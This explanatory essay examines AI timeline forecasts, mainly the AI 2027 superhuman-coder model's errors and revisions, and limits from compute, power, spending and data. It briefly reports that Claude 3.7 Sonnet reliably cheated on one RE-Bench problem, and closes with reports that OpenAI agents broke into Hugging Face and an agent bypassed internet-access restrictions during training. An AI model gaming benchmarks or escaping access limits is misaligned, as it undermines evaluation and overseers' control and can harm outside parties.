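Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. They define it as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of the company's computing power. Each run of their simulation draws the uncertain quantities at random from ranges they chose and calculates an arrival date. The forecast is the spread of dates over thousands of runs.

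### What the simulation varied

The simpler of AI 2027's two forecasting methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon. The table gives Lifland's settings for this method. Quantities listed without a range had the same value in every run.

| Quantity | Central value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | none |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Shortening of each doubling, if growth accelerates | 10% | none |
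| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Required success rate | 80% | none |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research in early 2025 | about 1.1 times | 1.03 to 1.3 times |
| Speed-up once a superhuman coder exists | 8.5 times | 2.5 to 40 times |
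| Share of AI progress that comes from algorithms | 50% | none |
| Speed-up of the compute part of progress | 1 (no change) | none |

titotal objected to the exact starting horizon because METR's own chart has error bars. The omission matters little, since an error of a factor of two moves the exponential curve's date by only 4.5 months. The authors did vary the doubling time, and getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 41 months at the fast end of its range and 147 months at the slow end.

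Treating the 10% reduction in each doubling time as certain was a more serious omission. Before counting any help from AI research, the same climb takes 51 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, 37 months at 10%, and 28 months at 15%. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reason for treating the doubling time as uncertain but the rate at which it shrinks as fixed, so this was a selective assumption. When Lifland gave the rate a range in May 2025, the median moved by only one month, because values above and below 10% largely cancel. The rate still matters, since the added uncertainty widens the spread of dates.

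Their reason for fixing the success rate was that a forecaster can express any change in it as a change in the required horizon. The code averaged the algorithmic speed-up with a constant 1 for compute, because AI that writes code speeds up work on algorithms but doesn't make companies buy chips any faster. A superhuman coder that made algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast would therefore make overall AI progress only 4.75 times as fast.

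Holding the compute part at 1 thus restrained the forecast, but it also left out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas, which faster coding doesn't supply. The authors also assumed that compute's growth rate would halve from 2029, when they expected investment to become harder to increase. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that steady exponential growth at half the old rate is implausible for those years.

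### The benchmark and the gaps

Lifland put more weight on another method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with an estimate of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses for its time horizons. The forecasters then add time for everything that real research requires but the benchmark doesn't test.

Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the benchmark's seven problems. They left out one because it was too easy to solve by luck, and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average.

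The AI 2027 forecasters estimated when the best score would reach 1.5 by fitting a logistic curve to the best scores so far. They had to guess the curve's ceiling, and chose about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by about half a year.

titotal pointed out that this test only tried ceilings above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never saturate the benchmark. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the curve had almost reached it already, a result he didn't believe either. The benchmark's creators had estimated a ceiling for each problem, and the midpoints of those estimates average 1.67. With that ceiling and the same growth rate, climbing from 0.6 to 1.5 would take about 40% longer than with a ceiling of 2.0.

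None of this affected the forecast directly, because the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. Each forecaster chose a range of saturation dates by judgement. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The authors say the curve informed these choices, and later reworded their explanation to make that clear. They also largely agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and blamed a lack of time.

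After saturation the model adds seven gaps, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to roughly a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
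| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation calculates the gap for longer tasks from a doubling time and a required horizon. For each of the other six gaps, it draws one number, and nothing else in the run changes the gap's size. This creates inconsistencies. For example, Lifland estimated the gap for large codebases by assuming that horizons would be doubling every three months at that stage. In an accelerating run, about eight doublings have already happened by then, which would have cut a doubling time that started at three months to 1.3 months.

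Lifland's estimate for work without tests shows that a single entry can depend on several guesses. He guessed that removing intermediate feedback from the benchmark would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because he guessed it was only part of the difficulty, then by 10% to 50% because he guessed that AI would already have solved most of the problem. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months.

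The model used lognormal distributions, so the median was the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, and a range of 0.8 to 45 months gave a median of 6. Jurkovic's rough calculation for the same gap began at 12 to 24 months, about half of which he thought AI would already have closed. He settled on a range of 0.5 to 18 months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to vaguer ones. The low end of that range pulls his median down to 3 months.

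With this method, the three forecasters' median dates were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. They used the same framework and data, and FutureSearch's estimate of the gap for longer tasks was the smallest of the three. Its later date reflects its larger estimates for the six constants, which add up to 62 months against Lifland's 24.5. Nobody can test such estimates until AI reaches that stage. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* adds that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor, and both groups adjusted their results for factors the model left out.

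### The speed-up error

Lifland had estimates for how much AI speeds up algorithmic research at the start of the simulation (1.1 times) and at the end (8.5 times), and needed a rule for the time between. Let u be the fraction of the necessary progress that AI has made so far. The code calculated the speed-up V as

V = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^u

Halfway through, V is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the rule to the extra speed, the part above 1:

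V = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^u

This gives 1.87 at the halfway point. He thought going from a 10% speed-up to 20% was about as hard as going from 100% to 200%, and only the second formula reflects that.

titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. With Lifland's values, the first formula drops to exactly 1 less than three months before the simulation starts, and it keeps falling further back. Using Jurkovic's settings, titotal got a speed-up of about 0.6 for 2022. Read literally, AI tools were making research much slower in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that they had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The formula Lifland intended can't fall below 1.

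A short calculation shows what the mistake did to the date. In the original model, the median run needed roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Averaging the algorithmic speed-up with the constant 1 for compute gives

time needed = 60 months × ∫₀¹ 2 / (1 + V(u)) du

This comes to 31 months with the formula in the code, 39 with the intended formula, and the full 60 with no speed-up. The eight-month difference between the two formulas is close to the nine months the authors found when they corrected the full simulation.

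The authors said they would have found the error if they had run the model backwards before publishing it. After the correction, the accelerating curve matched METR's past horizons much better, though they admitted this was partly luck. The exponential curve matched the three earliest measurements worse than before.

titotal also found that a widely shared chart of AI 2027's predicted time horizons hadn't come from the simulation. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the simulation used 10%. The authors later found that the code for the chart had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. None of this affected the forecast dates, but readers who compared new AI models with the chart were checking a curve that the forecast didn't use.

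### From August 2027 to November 2029

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. He published how much each change moved the median, which is the closest thing the original model has to a sensitivity analysis. The figures are in months, and a minus sign means an earlier date.

| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon method | Gaps method | Cause |
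|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 | 8 | corrected error |
| Acceleration becomes likelier as horizons grow | 5 | −1 | changed judgement |
| A range for the share of progress from software | 3 | 2 | changed judgement |
| That share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 | changed judgement |
| New projection of research staff | 0 | 4 | changed judgement |
| New projection of compute | 0 | 2 | changed judgement |
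| A range for the 10% shortening | 1 | 1 | changed judgement |
| All changes together | 18 | 15 | |

The rows don't add up exactly, because Lifland estimated each effect from a separate batch of 5,000 random runs.

The largest change corrected an assumption the authors hadn't noticed making. In the April version, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software improved twice as fast from then on. In the May version, each doubling of cumulative research effort yields the same amount of progress. If that total has been growing exponentially and AI permanently doubles everyone's research output, the total eventually becomes twice what it would have been. Software gains the progress from one extra doubling, then improves at its old rate unless AI keeps getting better at research.

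With Lifland's settings, the May changes moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the speed-up formula moved it another nine months, to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Correcting the two errors accounted for about 22 months of this 27-month delay, and changes of judgement accounted for the rest; none of it came from new measurements of AI.

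### The rebuilt model

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a new simulation, the AI Futures Model. It still extends METR's time horizon, but it projects computing power and research staff separately and includes the compute that researchers need for experiments. It drops RE-Bench and replaces the six constants with a single optional gap. The project says that data support only some of the model's values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

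With every setting at its median, the April 2025 model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if growth accelerated and September 2028 if it stayed exponential. The new model, in which growth accelerates, gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the delay of about five years among its causes:

| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | new data |
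| Other revised settings, mostly for time horizons | 0.4 years | changed judgement |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years | corrected errors and changed judgement |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year | changed judgement |
| Experiments need compute | 1 year | corrected omission |

New data account for about an eighth of the delay. That share depends on the choice of measure, because the authors looked only at 80% horizons and Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well on the 50% horizon. The two-year row includes diminishing returns, the faulty speed-up formula and a more pessimistic view of how useful AI will be along the way. The authors now expect a smaller speed-up from AI before it reaches superhuman coding, and the formula explains only about half of that reduction.

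The five years overlap with the earlier corrections, since the authors measured them from the original April version. The new model adds about two years to the corrected date of November 2029.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, tested how much his own date depended on the growth curve. His settings put the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, in about 2029. This is an easier target than the superhuman coder, which must also be faster and cheaper. Switching to a plain exponential at the long-run pace, with everything else unchanged, delayed the automated coder by about five years, to 2034. An exponential that doubles every four months, close to the recent pace, delayed it by only about one year, to 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that he should have kept everything else unchanged, because someone who expects horizons to stay finite has to interpret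 them differently and might need another threshold.

The authors' own forecasts differ from the model's output. The model gave a median of late 2030, but Lifland put his own in the middle of 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when the gaps method gave December 2028 and he chose 2030. His own median for a superhuman coder was therefore never 2027, the date that the corrections changed so much.

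AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in how the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported the change. Some reports compared the scenario's 2027, which had been the authors' most likely year, with new medians. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median falls well after the most likely year, so this comparison exaggerates the delay. Several newspapers also presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the dates came from Lifland's settings.

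### The updates of 2026

By December, Kokotajlo was uneasy about relying so heavily on METR's trend. He expected METR to have mostly given up measuring horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much to build and time. He wanted to extrapolate "coding uplift" instead, which is how many times faster people program with AI than without it. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which set out the authors' views as of April, repeats that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's. It adds that another possible sign would be AI for coding earning more than all software engineers combined.

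*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), released in August, changed how the model sets the level of effective compute at which coding becomes fully automated. The level can now be set from time horizons, uplift or revenue, and each author judges how much weight to give each one. The update also corrected the earlier version's failure to account for the fact that a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software.

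Uplift has a clear advantage because forecasters disagree about whether full automation needs a horizon of a month or a thousand years, but are much less uncertain about how large an uplift it would bring. The new method still involves a choice about acceleration. The AI Futures Project models the share of coding tasks that AI can do as a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some tasks to people.

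A simplified version shows what the ceiling does. If AI does a share f of the work in no time at all, programming goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) grows exponentially for ever. With a higher ceiling L, f reaches 100% on a definite date and the uplift becomes infinite. Measured from the curve's midpoint, when AI does about half the tasks, that date is

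ln(1 / (L − 1)) / r

years away, where r is the curve's growth rate. Raising the ceiling from 101% to 110% halves the wait. The ceiling therefore does much the same job as the 10% shortening did in the original model. The authors expect acceleration to matter less here than it does for time horizons, because uplift grows almost exponentially until full automation is near.

The August update also put progress at about 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of that pace, it would take 26 to 33 months and arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028, years before the December model's date. This is a crude extrapolation, because much of the scenario's progress comes late, when AI is doing most of the research. Still, the evidence from 2026 was moving the forecast back towards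 the original dates, and the AI Futures Project titled its November revision "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Are revisions of this size normal?

The project accepts that the April model had important limitations and some errors, and it paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding them. But it rejects titotal's description of the model as bad, arguing that large corrections are normal in a young field and that the only alternative to an imperfect model is intuition. One of its examples is an OpenAI forecaster's estimate that running transformative AI would take 100 million to 10 billion times as much computation as running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo thought was far too high. Another is Davidson's takeoff model, whose median moves from around 2040 to around 2030 with newer data, a bigger shift than any in the AI 2027 forecast.

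The original forecast was also wide, which counts in the authors' favour. Lifland's 80% interval for the time-horizon method ran from October 2025 to 2039, and every later median falls inside it. The corrected model still put the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at about 30%, enough to support the authors' claim that 2027 was plausible.

The defence is weaker for the particular dates. titotal wants a model to have strong conceptual support, or to have matched existing data, before anyone bases life decisions on it. The April version hadn't passed even the simple test of running it backwards. If corrections of two to five years are normal, anyone using the model should expect more of them. The large corrections of 2025 all made the date later, which fits Lifland's view that the factors missing from his models were more likely to cause delay. By the following autumn, the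 authors were moving their dates earlier.

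## Whether compute and data can keep growing

A chart of AI capability against time has no axis for money, chips or data. The line on it is straight partly because all of these grew at steady rates over the same years. Suppose, as a simplification, that an AI's time horizon rises with a fixed power of the compute used to train it:

horizon = constant × compute^a

If compute grows g-fold a year, the horizon grows g^a-fold. METR's horizons have grown about 3.6x a year since 2019 and training compute about 5x, so a is about 0.8. If compute growth fell to 2.5x a year, the horizon would double every 11 months instead of every six and a half, and no one could have predicted the slowdown from the chart alone. Anyone who extends the line for four more years at the old slope assumes that the largest training run will grow 625-fold.

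### Where the growth in compute comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5x a year. The performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023 (90% interval: 1.36x to 1.66x). Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2x a year, close to the reported 5x growth in compute.

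Some of the rising cost comes from longer training runs, since running the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year. Dividing the 3.5x yearly growth in cost by 1.4 leaves 2.5x yearly growth in spending on the chips in use at any one moment.

| Source of growth | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Spending on chips in use at one time | 2.5x |
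| Performance per dollar | 1.49x |
| Length of the training run | 1.4x |
| Product | 5.2x |

The split is rough, since the rates cover different periods, but it shows which part is likely to stop first. A developer who wants a model finished by a certain date can start training now or wait for better chips and methods. If those improve at a continuous rate r, a run that starts T years before the deadline delivers effective compute in proportion to

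T × e^(−r × T)

This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, which matches its published estimate of 8.6 months. In 2022, *The longest training run*, by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated a longer limit of 14 to 15 months. Under the formula above, that corresponds to combined progress of about 2.3x a year instead of 4x. Faster progress in algorithms therefore makes long training runs less worthwhile, and a forecaster who extrapolates each input separately misses this link.

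If the present trend continues, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

### How far spending can go

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results, 77% more than the year before. Four more years at that rate would give

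$725 billion × 1.77^4 ≈ $7.1 trillion

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grows 5% a year in nominal terms, the four companies' spending would rise from 0.6% of world output in 2026 to 1% in 2027, nearly 5% in 2030 and more than 100% in 2036.

The arithmetic proves that the growth rate must fall, but not when. Investors' past reactions are some guide to the timing. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers responded with disbelief, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If the extrapolation held, four companies would be spending that sum every year by 2030. By contrast, an economic model cited in the same post implies that it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result the post calls dubious.

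With spending growing 77% a year and performance per dollar 49%, the computing power the four companies buy would grow 2.6x a year. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.5x a year since 2024 for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, even though the four companies also build things other than AI data centres. The compute used in training runs has been growing about 5x a year, twice Epoch AI's figure. Longer runs explain a factor of 1.4 of that difference. The other factor of 1.4 has to come from leading developers taking a larger share of the world's chips or devoting more of their own to a single run.

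A few AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows only until they use all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used between 20% and 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's probably grew faster. If a group of companies with a quarter of the world's compute grows 4x a year while the supply grows 2.5x a year, it will have all of it in about three years, or around 2028. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander also expects a world compute bottleneck in about 2028, and lists it among the reasons AGI might come later than his median of 2034.

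After that, leading developers' computing power could grow only as fast as the supply. If total spending then only kept pace with world output, new computing power would grow about 1.6x a year.

### Four physical limits, two years on

Developers might be unable to build and run as much computing capacity as they can afford. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing at 4x a year, the rate Epoch used at the time. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate of GPT-4's training compute, an increase about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study covered technical feasibility and left open whether anyone would pay for runs that large.

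| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by two, and spreading the work over a longer run by three. The power needed would still rise about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). All US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024.

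Power supply has so far kept up with the growth of AI data centres. The largest are approaching 1 GW, and Epoch AI finds that companies can build one of that size in about two years. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, a 6 GW site would exist around the end of 2028. A separate 2025 Epoch paper, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion. Nobody has yet run a site of several gigawatts, so this part of the forecast is untested.

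The study projected that enough chips could be made for one developer to train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the standard Nvidia chip at the time, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The largest data centre today, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site would reach the equivalent of 100 million in the first half of 2030.

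Announced plans look slower than that. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, when the seven-month trend would give about 6 million, though another company's site may overtake it. Growth in chip sales has slowed as well. The total computing power of chips sold grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since. Epoch AI reports that the signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The low end of the 2024 range still looks achievable, because Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPU chips for Google in the third quarter of 2026.

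The latency limit comes from the time that signals and calculations take to pass through a model. Training proceeds in steps, and each must finish before the next begins. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond some size the extra data adds little. Larger models need more steps, and eventually there isn't time for them all. Even the low end of this limit is 15 times the size of the 2030 run, so latency would not constrain that run.

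The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though companies keep many of these figures secret. The 2030 run in the 2024 forecast is 400 times larger. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training compute would reach that size in spring 2029 if it grew 5x a year, in spring 2030 at 3.6x (the rate if runs stop getting longer), and in early 2032 at 2.5x (the growth rate of chip supply). The 2024 forecast can therefore hold even if runs stop getting longer, but it fails if leading developers stop increasing their share of the world's chips before 2030.

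### What slower compute does to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put compute into the forecast explicitly. In their model a time horizon depends on effective compute. Developers divide their compute between training and experiments, and experiments are what improve the algorithms. The model has no other input to algorithmic progress, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. After a short adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows at a fixed multiple, s, of the growth in experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

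growth of horizon = ε × (1 + s) × growth of compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic. ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate ε at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for s from other research, so the product is about 0.89. Their forecast needs only the product, which is the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth. For OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, the two growth rates are almost the same. In the model, if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves. It falls by 45% if the model includes human researchers.

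The ratio of the growth rates of two exponentially growing quantities is always constant, whether or not one causes the other, so OpenAI's record can't confirm the theoretical model. Whitfill and colleagues looked for separate evidence in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share algorithms but differ in size. They estimated most of the models' horizons from benchmark scores and plotted them against training compute. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each family, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The largest models fell a little below the line. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

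For future compute, the forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and then continues at the growth rate of the last projected year. Compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. As a result, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it reaches the same milestone seven years later than it otherwise would. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the returns to compute are also diminishing, and there are hints of this in the largest Llama and Qwen models, the delays grow further, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

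Later measurements weaken the specific dates. Whitfill and his co-authors started from a seven-month doubling time. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, all three of METR's doubling times put the one-month horizon in early 2028 or before, so a slowdown that starts in 2028 would come too late to delay it much. The derivation also requires horizons and compute both to have grown at constant rates, but METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, while Epoch AI describes training compute as a single steady trend since 2020. Something other than the amount of compute seems to have changed, and the model doesn't include it. Whatever the starting date, the model still implies that a slowdown in compute matters for distant milestones, such as a horizon of several years, even though it makes little difference to forecasts for 2027.

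### A smooth decline, a sudden break, or neither

Many forecasts include no slowdown, as is true of every straight line through METR's data. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending such lines much past one work-month, partly because compute growth might slow around 2030 and partly because AI may by then be speeding up research.

Other forecasters name a year when growth slows, as Lifland and Jurkovic did when they halved the growth rate of compute from 2029. Forecasters can instead let growth slow gradually, and a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter post on lead times gives a reason to do so. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but it waits about half a year to buy tens of thousands. Building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next step, so each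 tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. Without the delays it would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the delays would push that back to around 2035 and lower average growth to about 1.5x a year.

The choice of growth assumption makes little difference to forecasts at first but a large difference later. The table shows how long compute takes to grow 100-fold and 10,000-fold, given an initial growth rate of 5x (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year.

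| Treatment of the growth rate (orders of magnitude a year) | Years to 100-fold | Years to 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Halves after three years | 2.9 | 8.4 |
| Falls by 10% each year | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Falls by 20% each year | 3.8 | never |

In the last row, compute levels off at 3,125 times its starting value. The second and third rows give nearly the same dates, so the size of the slowdown matters more than whether it is sudden or gradual. A gradual decline is easier to justify, but the forecaster still has to assume a rate, and the larger goal is reachable at 10% but not at 20%.

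Evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show the slowdown the lead-time argument predicts. Epoch AI reported in November that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, both faster than the 2.2x in the 2025 post. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, who wrote the post, had allowed for some of this. They noted that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days and that longer waits might add less than they expected.

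The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. Two one-time gains are due to run out at about that time. Training runs reach their best length around 2027. The rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores, also has to slow once it takes up much of the computing budget, as Popst argued. Growth in compute per training run could therefore plausibly slow from 2027. Capability growth may not slow immediately, because better methods can still make up for part of the loss.

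### The stock of human text

Data is the input with the clearest physical limit, since people have written a finite amount of text, but forecasts of when developers will use it up have changed. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and carefully filtered web pages contained about 9 trillion words. The largest training sets already held about 2 trillion words and were doubling every 15.8 months, or growing 1.7x a year, while the stock of text grew by 4% or 5% a year. At those rates, training sets would match the stock in about three years, and the paper concluded that this text would probably run out before 2026. It estimated that there were between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words of lower-quality text, which would last until between 2030 and 2050.

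In the 2024 version of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues instead compared training sets with the effective stock of all public human text on the indexed web, about 400 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They estimated that a single training run would first use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. This was at least two years later than the 2022 version had projected, mostly because the new estimate counted much more text as usable.

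The new date rests on a simple relation. Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and the best use of a given amount of compute, C, is about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of tokens, D, is then

D = √(20 × C / 6)

Data needs grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 5x a year, training sets grow 2.2x. Llama 3, released in 2024, used 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, training sets would reach 400 trillion tokens in about four years, which agrees with the median of 2028. The corresponding training run would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers who train smaller models on extra data, to make them cheaper to run, would reach 400 trillion tokens about a year earlier.

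The 2030 run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens by this formula, twice the effective stock, so Epoch AI's forecast that scaling can continue to 2030 relies on something besides public text. Its 2024 study suggested that images, video and audio might triple the supply. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that it would also delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more isn't practical either, because ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

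### Making data with compute

AI models can write far more than people do. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. If such output is useful for training, the supply of data grows with the compute used to produce it, and forecasters are wrong to treat data as a fixed stock.

The usefulness of model-generated training data depends on how it is checked. A model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered writing produces text that is less varied and less realistic than the original human text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Filtering works better where a computer can judge the result. In mathematics, for example, a model can attempt a problem many times, and developers can train the next model on the solutions that a checking program marks as correct. Reinforcement learning uses the checker's results directly as a training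 signal. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from computer-generated examples.

Several things limit this supply:

- Somebody has to build tasks with reliable checkers. Where no checker exists, as in much writing and long-range planning, Villalobos and colleagues found it unclear whether synthetic data would help.
- The tasks must suit the model's level. A verdict of pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds about half the time. At a success rate of 1% it carries about 0.08 bits on average.
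- Longer tasks use more compute for each verdict. An attempt that runs for days may end in the same single pass or fail as one that lasts a minute.

Generating data also uses the same chips as training. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that user demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so paying customers compete for those chips too. The data limit has largely become a compute limit for tasks that a computer can check, but a shortage of data may still hold back progress on other tasks. Alexander gives a related reason to expect late dates, which is that training data is scarcest at the highest levels of human ability.

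These arguments make it reasonable to stop treating the shortage of text as a hard limit in 2028, but they don't justify leaving data out of a forecast, as Cotra did on the grounds that it would be cheap. Skilled people take a long time to build good checkers for difficult work, and nobody has published a growth rate for these checkers.

### Deliberate pauses

The limits discussed so far restrict what developers can do, but developers might also choose to slow down, or governments might force them to. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that exponential growth will continue through the decade, but lists "changes in societal coordination", such as tight regulation or a turn in investor sentiment, among the most credible reasons the trend might break. Forecasters who extend a trend usually assume, without saying so, that no such change will happen.

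In 2026 that assumption failed, at least briefly. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it delayed its largest planned run until August 28. In late September it announced a wider pause on training and testing its most capable models because an agent in a training run had bypassed restrictions on internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

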